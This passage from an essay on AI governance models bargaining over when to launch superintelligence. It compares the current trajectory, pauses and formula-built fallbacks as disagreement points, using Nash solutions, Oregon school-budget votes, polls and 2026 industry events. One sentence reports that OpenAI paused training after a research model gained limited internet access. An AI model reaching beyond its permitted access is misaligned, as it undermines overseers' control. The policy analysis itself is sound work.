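A forecast that includes new rules is closest to what would happen, but it is partly circular. Suppose the forecaster expects a law in two years because she thinks people who want speed and people who want caution will have reached a compromise by then. Using her forecast as the fallback makes that compromise the starting point for the bargaining that is supposed to produce it. If the compromise is efficient, the Nash solution returns it unchanged.

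### The pace of AI at the end of 2026

The best public estimate of the current pace comes from METR, an independent evaluator whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

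That range is wide for a disagreement point, which is supposed to be fixed. If superintelligence was twelve years away at the old rate, it would be 9.2 years away at 1.3 times that rate, six years at twice the rate, and four years at three times the rate. In the worked example, the corresponding Nash delays are 9.2, 6 and 4.5 years. These figures assume that the rate stays constant, but it may change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or that developers could run into bottlenecks.

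The trajectory is also harder to observe than its supporters suggest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Different measures give very different impressions. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but METR's estimate implies a much smaller increase in how fast the models improve.

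The two main state AI laws in the United States may make development safer, but they don't limit its pace, which they leave largely to the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally.

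The companies have shown some restraint. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. A significant number of workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Under OpenAI's new procedures, staff must pause a training run or evaluation after a safety alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic's training has also been delayed, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). But neither company was stopping, as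 Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August, and OpenAI's two pauses together lasted less than a month.

On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They want the ability to slow down later, and Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are not calling for a change of pace now. The signatories say that the world currently lacks these tools. If they are right, many of the longer delays in the worked example are not yet in the feasible set.

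Amodei went further in November, outlining legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. There would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If five such steps separated today's models from superintelligence, the waits would add ten to fifteen months. In the worked example, adding a year to a three-year trajectory would shorten the Nash delay from 4.8 to 4.5 years, because people now alive would have even less to gain from a deal.

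At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate its safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On December 7, Altman also called for common limits on how fast AI can improve itself, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. Neither kind of limit fixes a launch date, so a forecaster would have to guess how long each stage would last.

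It is unclear whether new rules would slow development. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. But under its terms, as Basu (2026) summarizes them in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the companies are to press ahead and police themselves. The White House has also proposed a framework that would override state AI laws (AGORA, 2026, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*). A forecast that includes expected rules could therefore predict faster or slower development than one that holds today's rules fixed.

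### Reversion points

In political science, the *reversion point* is the policy that applies if a vote fails. Its effect depends on who may make proposals. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies an official, the *agenda setter*, who wants the largest possible budget and can present voters with a single take-it-or-leave-it figure.

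Suppose the median voter wants a school budget of $900 per pupil, and every voter dislikes a dollar above their ideal as much as a dollar below it. If a rejected proposal means $800, the setter can win approval for $1,000, which is as far from the median voter's ideal. If rejection means $300, she can get $1,500. If the reversion is $900 or more, no higher budget can win a majority. The voters would therefore be better off letting her spend $800 without asking them, because she could no longer threaten them with $300. Romer and Rosenthal point out the seemingly perverse result that giving an official more power to tax without a vote can lead to lower taxes.

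Oregon's school budgets allow a test of the model. State law let each district raise an amount without a vote that was based on its 1916 spending and grew by 6 percent a year, so the fallback budget was largely a historical accident. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed votes in 111 districts for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Proposed budgets were 14.3 percent higher in districts whose fallback was just below this threshold than in districts whose fallback was just above it. The standard error implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 25 percent.

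In some districts, schools closed for several months after voters turned down the budget. Voters in 69 of the 111 districts approved a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. School officials seldom made large concessions after a defeat. Of the 42 districts that held a second vote, 16 resubmitted the same budget and three submitted a slightly higher one. Ladha and colleagues suggest that as closure became more likely, more supporters turned out and some opponents changed their minds.

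Above the threshold, the evidence does not support the simplest version of the model, which predicts a lower proposal when the reversion is higher. A reversion 10 percent higher went with a proposal about 2 percent higher. Uncertainty about turnout can explain this, but the result suggests that a poor reversion helps the setter mainly when the proposal's failure would be a disaster.

A later reform is a better test because it changed the reversion. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending if a vote failed. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to use the reversion as a threat.

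Voters' beliefs about the reversion also matter. Ladha and colleagues found that voters acted as if state aid did not exist, which made failure look worse to them than it was. This may have changed later. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) studied votes between 1981 and 1986 and found that large districts used state aid to replace local property taxes almost dollar for dollar.

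The fallback would matter even more if one side controlled the agenda. Suppose a cautious government could put a single launch date to voters who care only about people now alive. In the worked example, these voters would accept a delay of up to 5.8 years if rejection meant a launch after three years, and up to 9.9 years if it meant an immediate launch. If rejection meant the reckless race, they would accept the full 34.1 years that is best on the longtermist view. Across the same three fallbacks, the Nash delay rises only from 4.8 to 9.0 years, because both sides share the gains.

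### When today's deal is tomorrow's status quo

Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote, but laws usually stay in force until someone replaces them, so a deal made today becomes the fallback in the next negotiation. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, show that this can intensify conflict and make the parties less responsive to new circumstances, and that in some cases they never agree to any change.

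Suppose AI development is fast, and two governments must both consent to any change in its pace. After a serious incident, slowing down this year would be worth one unit to the government that favours speed and five to the cautious one. Next year, conditions will return to normal, and a slower pace would then leave the first government three units worse off and the second three units better off. If the slowdown expires after a year, both governments gain. If it lasts until both agree to end it, the cautious government will keep it in place next year, and the government that favours speed will lose three units after gaining one. That government will therefore refuse the slowdown, even though both would benefit from it this year.

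An expiry date makes a concession easier to give. OpenAI's pauses were temporary, so pausing for two weeks in August did not commit the company to pausing in the autumn. A company that signs a voluntary accord while the government is considering making it law takes a greater risk. According to Amodei, for example, the White House accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry after Anthropic made its promise about outside evaluators.

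But a deal protects nobody after it expires. In the worked example, the longtermist side lost the last year and a half of an agreed delay when talks reopened with an immediate launch as the fallback. If the original agreement had stayed in force until both sides agreed to replace it, people now alive could not have brought the launch forward on their own. The longtermist side might even accept a weaker rule than it wants in order to have a better fallback next time. For the same reason, the other side might resist a mild rule more strongly than the rule itself seems to justify.

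### The charge of status quo bias

The current pace results from investment, rivalry and technical luck, and nobody chose it as a fair balance between living and future generations. Oregon's 1916 budgets were a similarly arbitrary basis for school spending in 1971. It is unclear why the current pace should have any special standing as the fallback.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever exists. Someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad is asked whether decreasing it would be bad too. If she says yes, she should explain why the present amount is better than either more or less. If she has no explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. A minister who opposes both speeding AI up by three years and slowing it down by three years would need to give such an explanation.

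Neither side in the worked example fails this test. If the trajectory leads to a launch after six years, people now alive would prefer an earlier date and longtermists a later one. The test is more awkward for an arbitrator who makes the trajectory the fallback, because she must ask whether she would have defended a 20-year trajectory just as firmly if that had been the forecast. If she would, the agreed delay would change from six years to 20, although the risks and the moral views would be the same. She can reply that real negotiators would behave this way, but that is a weak defence of the result's fairness.

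The usual reply is that changing course is itself harmful. A sudden slowdown would leave data centres idle and disrupt the plans of everyone who relied on them, while a sudden acceleration would give schools, employers and regulators less time to adjust. These harms could be decisive when there is little to gain from a change. In the worked example, if the current trajectory leads to a launch after three years, no deal gives people now alive more than three extra life-years on average. They would reject every deal if the harm to them from changing course outweighed a gain of that size.

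Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* helps separate such costs from bias. Suppose an earthquake destroys chip factories, which would delay superintelligence by four years, and the minister supports a crash programme to restore the original date. The factories then reopen sooner than expected, so keeping the programme would bring superintelligence four years earlier than the original date. If she would still keep it, she has reason to think the programme would have been good even without the earthquake. Her earlier opposition to speeding up may then have been status quo bias, unless the cost of starting the programme explains it. If she would cancel the programme, she seems to favour the original date, and she still has to explain why it is best.

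Another reply is that it can be unfair to change the rules after people have relied on them. But many people chose careers, saved for retirement and had children without expecting superintelligence within a few years. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, the expectations people formed in 2024 or early 2025 may favour the old pace over the current one. And relying on an expected future may entitle people to notice or compensation without making that future the disagreement point.

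### A trajectory between the two ideal delays

If the current trajectory leads to a launch between the two ideal delays in the worked example, 4.3 and 34.1 years, any change to the launch date hurts one side. With a launch due after six years, waiting one more year raises the chance of a good future by about 1.5 percentage points, but people now alive lose 5.6 life-years on average. Launching a year earlier gives them 3.2 life-years but lowers the chance of a good future by 1.6 points. Political scientists call this kind of range a *gridlock interval*, because whoever would lose from a change can veto it.

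If the two sides bargain over the date alone, making the trajectory the fallback then lets the side that prefers it block any change. If the trajectory is six years, longtermists have to accept six, however much they would gain from a seventh. They could still offer something in return for a later date, such as money for medical research, or both sides could look for a safer way to use the same six years.

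This depends on both sides knowing when the launch will come. Suppose instead that without a deal it is equally likely to come after three years or after 15. The average result is 962 life-years and an 85 percent chance of a good future. Both sides would prefer a certain launch after any delay between about 7.2 and 11.4 years, and the Nash solution is a delay of 9.3 years. Both gain because the agreement replaces a gamble with a fixed date in between. If they learned before agreeing that the launch would come after 15 years, people now alive would still want an earlier date, but the longtermist side would no longer have a reason to accept one.

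## A pause as the fallback

The main reason to treat the current trajectory as the fallback is that it would continue without anyone's agreement. Supporters of a pause as the fallback appeal to fairness. They say that if people cannot agree on whether to take a risk with everyone's life, nobody should take it until they agree.

### Four kinds of pause

A pause can be short, long with a fixed end date, conditional or permanent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for a short one in March 2023. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the institute's letter called for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

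The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), calls for a conditional pause. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and firm public support for going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed it, but they interpret it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The text allows both readings because its conditions might be met soon or never.

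By Bostrom's account, Yudkowsky and Soares go further, proposing a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. But they also suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses might one day guide the world through the transition, so their ban also seems to have an end condition. Their case does not need an argument about fair starting points, because both moral views reject an immediate launch if it would almost certainly kill everyone.

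The table applies the formulas from the worked example to a short pause and to three conditional ones.

| Fallback | Launch after (years) | Life-years for people now alive | Chance of a good future | Nash delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year pause, then launch | 1.0 | 996 | 73% | 5.5 |
| Pause until launch risk is 5% | 17.9 | 864 | 93% | 17.9 |
| Pause until launch risk is 1% | 34.0 | 615 | 95.7% | 34.0 |
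| Pause until launch risk is 0.1% | 57.0 | 366 | 94.4% | 29.5 |

With the short pause as the fallback, the agreed delay is slightly shorter than the 5.8 years reached when the fallback was an immediate launch. The pauses that end at a risk of 5 or 1 percent already lead to efficient launch dates, so the two sides agree to the fallback itself. Under the strictest condition, humanity is exposed to other dangers for so long that the longtermist side would accept an earlier launch, and the agreed delay is 4.5 years shorter than under the 1 percent condition. If the condition is never met, the pause is a permanent ban, which gave an agreed delay of 9.7 years.

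These figures assume that the pause ends on time. If the pause with the 1 percent condition instead has a one in ten chance of becoming a permanent ban, the Nash delay falls from 34 years to about 18. If the chance is one in two, the delay is 11.5 years.

### No launch without consent

The argument from consent has three premises:

1. Nobody may expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent.
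2. Launching superintelligence would expose everyone to such a risk.
3. If the parties fail to agree, some people have not consented.

It follows that nobody may launch without an agreement, and that bargaining should start from there.

The first premise needs qualification, since every driver exposes pedestrians to a small risk without asking them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving arguably meets this criterion, because pedestrians also depend on ambulances and deliveries. A launch could meet it too if its benefits reached everyone and the risk were low enough. A defender of the consent argument would have to show that the benefits would not be shared, or that some risks are too large for any benefit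 to justify without consent.

A prohibition can also create debts. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considers a person with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. He argues that the people who become safer owe the driver compensation for the disadvantage. If he is right, then even if a pause is legitimate, the people it protects could owe something to patients who lose the chance of a cure. They could settle that debt by paying for medical research.

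It is also unclear whose consent would be enough. Haggstrom asks only for a solid majority, because he grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition. But if 70 percent of the world votes to launch, the other 30 percent still face the risk against their will. Majority approval might make a launch legitimate, as it does a tax. The argument would then depend on democratic authority instead of individual consent, and its defenders would have to explain why a launch requires a majority while a pause can go ahead without one.

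### Surgery or Russian roulette

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks heart surgery is a better comparison, because a roulette player who puts down the gun is safe, while a patient who refuses surgery is still ill. The patient would ask how much risk she can tolerate, how much better her life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available. People deciding when to launch a superintelligence face similar questions.

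The comparison also raises an objection to the consent argument, since few of the 170,000 people who die every day agreed to wait for safer AI. At that rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause. Some of them would have died even after a successful launch, but many might not have.

Surgery differs from a launch in two ways. The patient chooses the risk for herself, whereas a developer would choose it for everyone. Her operation also endangers only one life. If eight billion people each had an operation with a 10 percent risk of death, about 800 million would die and humanity would survive. A launch with a 10 percent risk of killing everyone has the same expected death toll, but it could end humanity. A person-affecting utilitarian who counts life-years would rate the two about equally, but a longtermist would consider the launch far worse. The surgery analogy therefore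 expresses the person-affecting case well but leaves out most of the longtermist one.

### Killing and letting die

Supporters of a pause can answer the point about daily deaths by distinguishing between doing harm and allowing it. A developer whose AI kills people has killed them, whereas a developer who waits has let people die of diseases it did not cause. Most people think killing needs a much stronger justification than failing to save someone, which would explain why launching requires consent and waiting does not.

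The distinction between killing and letting die helps a developer who chooses to wait more than a government that forces developers to wait. Someone who blocks an ambulance with a car has done more than let the patient die. The government could reply that the ambulance was about to drive through a crowd, and that people may stop a rescue that endangers bystanders. This reply is good if launching the AI would wrong the people it puts at risk. The first premise of the consent argument was supposed to establish that it would, so the distinction cannot settle the matter on its own.

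Using the distinction to choose a disagreement point raises a further difficulty. A person who fully accepted either view in the worked example would judge a launch date only by its effect on life-years or on humanity's chance of a good future. That person would see no moral difference between a death from AI and a death from cancer that an earlier launch would have prevented.

### Keeping the options open

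The argument from irreversibility, which does not depend on rights, is that people who disagree and expect to learn more should choose the course that leaves the other options open. That course is a pause, because people can end a pause whenever they decide to, but nobody can undo a catastrophic launch.

The value of learning about the risk can be large even if only people now alive count. Suppose an immediate launch is equally likely to carry a risk of 2 percent or 50 percent, and a year of tests would reveal which. If the other figures are those of the worked example, the best plan for people now alive without the tests is to launch after 2.9 years, which gives them 1,052 life-years on average. With the tests, they would launch after one year if the risk was low and after about nine and a half years if it was high, which raises the average to 1,120.

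But if both sides benefit from a year of tests, they have a reason to put it in their agreement. This does not show that they should have to pause if they fail to agree.

A pause also closes some options. A person who dies in the third year of a pause loses all her options, even if humanity can still launch later. The pause may also be hard to end. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps finding a reason to wait another minute. Whoever controls the launch could keep postponing it in the same way. This could happen even without weakness of will if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group of leaders may have its own reasons for waiting another few decades.

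Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. The arrangements that stop people from breaking a pause also make it easier to prolong, so it is hard to make a pause both secure and temporary.

### Who would enforce it

If talks about the pace of AI development collapse, developers will continue unless something stops them. A worldwide pause would need laws, inspectors and a treaty, and governments that have just failed to agree on a launch date are unlikely to sign such a treaty. A pause is therefore a poor prediction of what would follow a failure to agree. Most Americans do not expect a pause either. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, 67 percent thought that somebody would develop superhuman AI,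 and 23 percent thought that something would prevent it.

The prediction would be more accurate if a pause were already the law. In many countries, a company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so if the two disagree, the medicine stays off the market. A licensing law for superintelligence could work the same way. But legislators would have to pass it first, and the people who now disagree about launch dates would disagree about the terms of the licence.

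Some pauses need less agreement than others. A developer ahead of its rivals can use its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it requires no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months at most, so a pause of this kind could not produce the longer delays in the table.

A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries a greater risk of bureaucracy and of work moving into the military. Bostrom thinks it is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. An international prohibition with good inspections could also cover military work, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue, which makes it more likely to become permanent. He suggests a narrower deal might be possible, in which the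 United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Four of them concern only the campaign. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them. Governments may notice how important AI is and compete harder for it. Some campaigners may turn to violence, and AI companies may unite against safety researchers. These could be good reasons not to campaign for a pause, but they do not affect how good or bad a pause would be as a fallback.

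The other ten do affect it. In some, the pause delays very little because development moves abroad, continues in secret or continues under a national security exemption, or because the parties to a treaty cheat and accuse one another of it, possibly to the point of war. The fallback is then closer to a race, and the people still racing may be the least careful.

In other cases, the pause holds but makes the eventual launch more dangerous. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends and society has had no practice with weaker systems. A pause that comes too early may leave the public unwilling to support another one when it would do more good. Badly designed rules can slow useful products without reducing the main danger.

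The pause may also do damage while it lasts. An economic slump could make politics more hostile, and a system strong enough to enforce the pause could push governments towards totalitarianism. People would spend longer exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced. Finally, a temporary pause could become a permanent ban.

Bostrom calls many of these outcomes quite plausible but assigns them no probabilities. He also acknowledges that a failed campaign might do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research. Some of the dangers exist even without a pause, since armed forces want AI anyway. The model assumes that every year of waiting makes the launch safer, so the list gives reason to think the table's figures for long pauses are too optimistic, but we can't use it to estimate by how much.

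### Who gains from a pause as the default

If the fallback is a pause that works, anyone who would rather wait can get what they want by refusing every offer. With a conditional pause, much of that power belongs to whoever decides whether the conditions have been met. A minority of cautious experts might be able to block a "broad scientific consensus". The public could withhold its support for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as fear of losing jobs.

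Many longtermists would also count a permanent ban as a disaster, although they may seem the obvious winners if a pause is the fallback. In the worked example, a launch after six years gives an 83 percent chance of a good future. A pause until the risk is 1 percent gives a better chance only if the probability that it becomes permanent is below about 13 percent. If that probability is higher, longtermists should prefer the early launch.

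The pause can still be the better fallback for longtermists when it is much more likely to become permanent. If it has an even chance of becoming permanent, it gives humanity only a 48 percent chance of a good future. People now alive would expect 328 life-years on average under the pause, compared with 1,012 under the six-year launch, so they would agree to a delay of 11.5 years to avoid it. That delay would raise the chance of a good future to 89 percent. Longtermists therefore do better with the pause as the fallback, unless talks fail more than about 15 percent of the time, in which case the six-year launch is safer.

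### What the polls measure

Opinion polls in the United States consistently find that people want AI to develop more slowly:

- In February 2026, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Another 16 percent were not sure.
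- In May, YouGov (2026) found 71 percent answering "too fast" and 2 percent "too slow". In a similar poll a few weeks later, majorities of Democrats (71 percent), Republicans (66 percent) and independents (59 percent) thought the advance was too quick.
- In late September, 64 percent of 2,140 adults thought that AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8 percent thought it was too slow, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, put the share answering "about right" at 27 percent.

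Some poll questions about the pace of AI don't measure what pace people want. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 percent of Americans thought AI was moving faster than they had expected, but people who welcome that speed could give the same answer. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) describes a 2025 poll in which 77 percent favoured companies that "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". That wording combines going slowly with getting it right, which few people would oppose.

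"Too quickly" also doesn't show how much slower people want AI development to be. If the current trajectory led to a launch after three years, both sides in the worked example would call it too fast, even though one wants a delay of 4.3 years and the other 34.1.

The Bryson Gillette survey gave respondents a description of superhuman AI and a short account of the controversy over it, then asked about specific policies. It found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The second view was held by 30 percent of the whole sample, which leaves about 34 percent for the first. The two groups want different fallbacks, since the first would accept a pause that ends once safety is proven and the second wants a permanent ban.

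Respondents could also support several approaches at once. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe, so at least 37 percent must have supported both. Only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from this that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But about 11 percent thought superhuman AI should go ahead through normal business processes, and competition between businesses can produce a race. A year later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summed up its own poll by saying that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

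The polls also complicate Bostrom's point that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch. YouGov found that 18 percent of Americans aged 45 and over thought the pace was about right, compared with 28 percent of younger adults. In the 2025 poll reported in AURN News, 91 percent of baby boomers wanted companies to go slowly, compared with 63 percent of millennials. Bostrom notes that stated preferences can differ from self-interest, because people disagree about the risks or care about their grandchildren. Many older people may also not believe that AI could give them centuries of life.

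None of these polls included a question about what should happen if people cannot agree. A voter could want a ten-year pause and still think that development should continue until a majority votes for one. Another could want AI soon but think that nobody should launch it without a vote. The first would count as a supporter of slowing down and the second as an opponent, even though only the second wants a pause as the fallback.

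## Fallbacks built by formula: lotteries, worst cases and divided resources

People who disagree about the pace of AI tend to disagree about whether the fallback policy should be a race, the current trajectory or a pause. They can avoid that dispute by calculating the disagreement point from the available options and the two sides' preferences, which also means that nobody has to predict what would happen without a deal.

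Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three formulas of this sort:

- The *random dictator point* comes from a lottery in which each view's chance of winning equals the credence in it. The winning view's favourite option is chosen, and the disagreement point is the average result for each view.
- The *overall worst case* combines the lowest utility that each view could get from any available option.
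- The *frontier worst case* does the same but counts only options on the Pareto frontier.

The two worst cases usually cannot both happen, because the option that is worst for one view may not be worst for the other.

### Options that nobody wants

Abdullah's grant applications showed the problem with using the overall worst case as the disagreement point. Adding the worthless rat study switches the Nash solution from disease eradication to cash transfers. Without the study, eradication offers gains of 5 and 9 over the disagreement point, with a product of 45, while cash offers no gain on the theory that counts all sentient creatures, so its product is 0. With the study, the products are 585 for eradication and 600 for cash. On the all-creatures theory, both grants are now so much better than the rat study that the difference between them hardly matters, so cash's slight advantage on the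 humans-only theory decides the outcome.

The launch dates in the worked example behave the same way. The table shows how the overall worst case depends on which options are listed.

| Options on the list | Overall worst case | Nash delay from it (years) | Nash delay from the frontier worst case (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays of up to 50 years | 429 life-years, 70% | 14.0 | 14.7 |
| Delays of up to 100 years | 152 life-years, 70% | 16.3 | 14.7 |
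| Any delay, or a permanent ban | 40 life-years, 0% | 9.7 | 14.7 |

Neither side wants a launch after 100 years, but including it among the options lengthens the agreed delay by more than two years because it makes the worst case worse for people now alive. Including a ban shortens the delay because a ban is also a disaster for longtermists. Neither option changes the delay if the worst case is drawn only from outcomes on the frontier.

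The frontier worst case can still respond to extreme proposals that are efficient. Suppose someone designs a 60-year safety programme that would give humanity a 95.8 percent chance of a good future, 0.1 percentage points more than the best launch date in the model, but would leave people now alive with 350 life-years. The programme is on the frontier because nothing else is as good for longtermists. The frontier worst case for the living falls from 614 life-years to 350, and the Nash delay rises from 14.7 years to 17.8. With the random dictator point at equal credence, the delay rises to 17.4 years. A group could therefore improve its terms by inventing a plan that it values only slightly more than its previous favourite and that the other side hates.

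### Why two formulas give the same date

With equal credence, the random dictator point is an even chance of launching after 4.3 years or after 34.1 years. It averages 815 life-years and an 88.0 percent chance of a good future. The frontier worst case is much lower, at 614 life-years and 80.2 percent, but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give a delay of about 14.7 years from either point. Launching then gives people now alive an expected 914 life-years and humanity a 91.8 percent chance of a good future.

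To see why, we can rescale each side's utility so that it is 0 at the other side's favourite date and 1 at its own. The frontier worst case is then (0, 0) and the random dictator point is (½, ½). The frontier between the two favourite dates is also almost symmetrical. A ten-year delay gives the living 0.91 and the longtermists 0.51, and a delay of just under 21 years gives almost exactly the reverse. Both solutions treat the parties equally when the problem is symmetrical, so each side gets about 0.75 from either disagreement point.

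The near-symmetry comes from the model's particular numbers, but it holds when the starting risk changes. Raising that risk from 30 to 50 percent postpones both favourite dates and the agreed date by 5.1 years, and the launch risk at the agreed date is 6.9 percent in both cases. If the starting risk is only 10 percent, the living would prefer to launch at once, and the Nash delay is 7.8 years with the random dictator point as the fallback and 8.2 years with the frontier worst case.

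The background hazard matters more. If it is a tenth as large, the longtermists' favourite delay grows from 34 years to 57, and both formulas give a Nash delay of about 18.2 years. Any uncertainty about a side's favourite option also makes a fallback calculated from that option uncertain.

Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, uses the random dictator idea without needing a separate bargaining solution. If talks fail, a fair draw decides which player chooses the outcome. Neither player will accept less than the average result of that draw, which rules out some options. The draw can then be repeated with the remaining options. In the worked example, the range of possible delays shrinks from 4.3–34.1 years to 9.9–21.0, then to 13.7–15.8, converging on 14.7. Soileau also requires a player with several equal favourites to choose the one that is best for the other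 player. Without such a rule, the random dictator point is undefined when favourites are tied.

### Unequal credence

Unequal credences change the odds in the lottery. If a person also uses her credences as bargaining weights, they count twice.

| Credence in the person-affecting view | Random dictator point | Nash delay, equal weights (years) | Nash delay, weighted by credence (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
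| 10% | 654 life-years, 94.1% | 24.7 | 28.9 |
| 30% | 734 life-years, 91.0% | 18.7 | 20.8 |
| 50% | 815 life-years, 88.0% | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| 70% | 895 life-years, 84.9% | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 976 life-years, 81.8% | 7.8 | 6.1 |

The frontier worst case doesn't depend on credence, so credence can affect the delay only through the weights. With this fallback, the weighted Nash delay is 23.9 years at 10 percent credence in the person-affecting view and 8.2 years at 90 percent. These delays are less extreme than those in the last column.

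A lottery fallback also puts risk-averse theories at a disadvantage, as Lloyd points out in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. He imagines a donor with 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 percent in one that favours climate charities. If both theories are neutral about risk, the random dictator version of the Nash solution gives health 60 percent of the money. If the health theory is instead risk-averse, and ranks a guaranteed 36 percent of the money equal to a 60 percent chance of all of it, health gets only about half. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share.

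### A contest instead of a lottery

Between groups of people, the lottery could be a real struggle for power. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, racing against animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Whoever controls the first artificial general intelligence gets its way. If each side has an even chance and scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race is worth 50 to each. Under a compromise, the welfarists might remove the animals that ecologists care about least, such as many of the insects, but keep some of every species. Tomasik guesses that this could be worth about 60 to each side.

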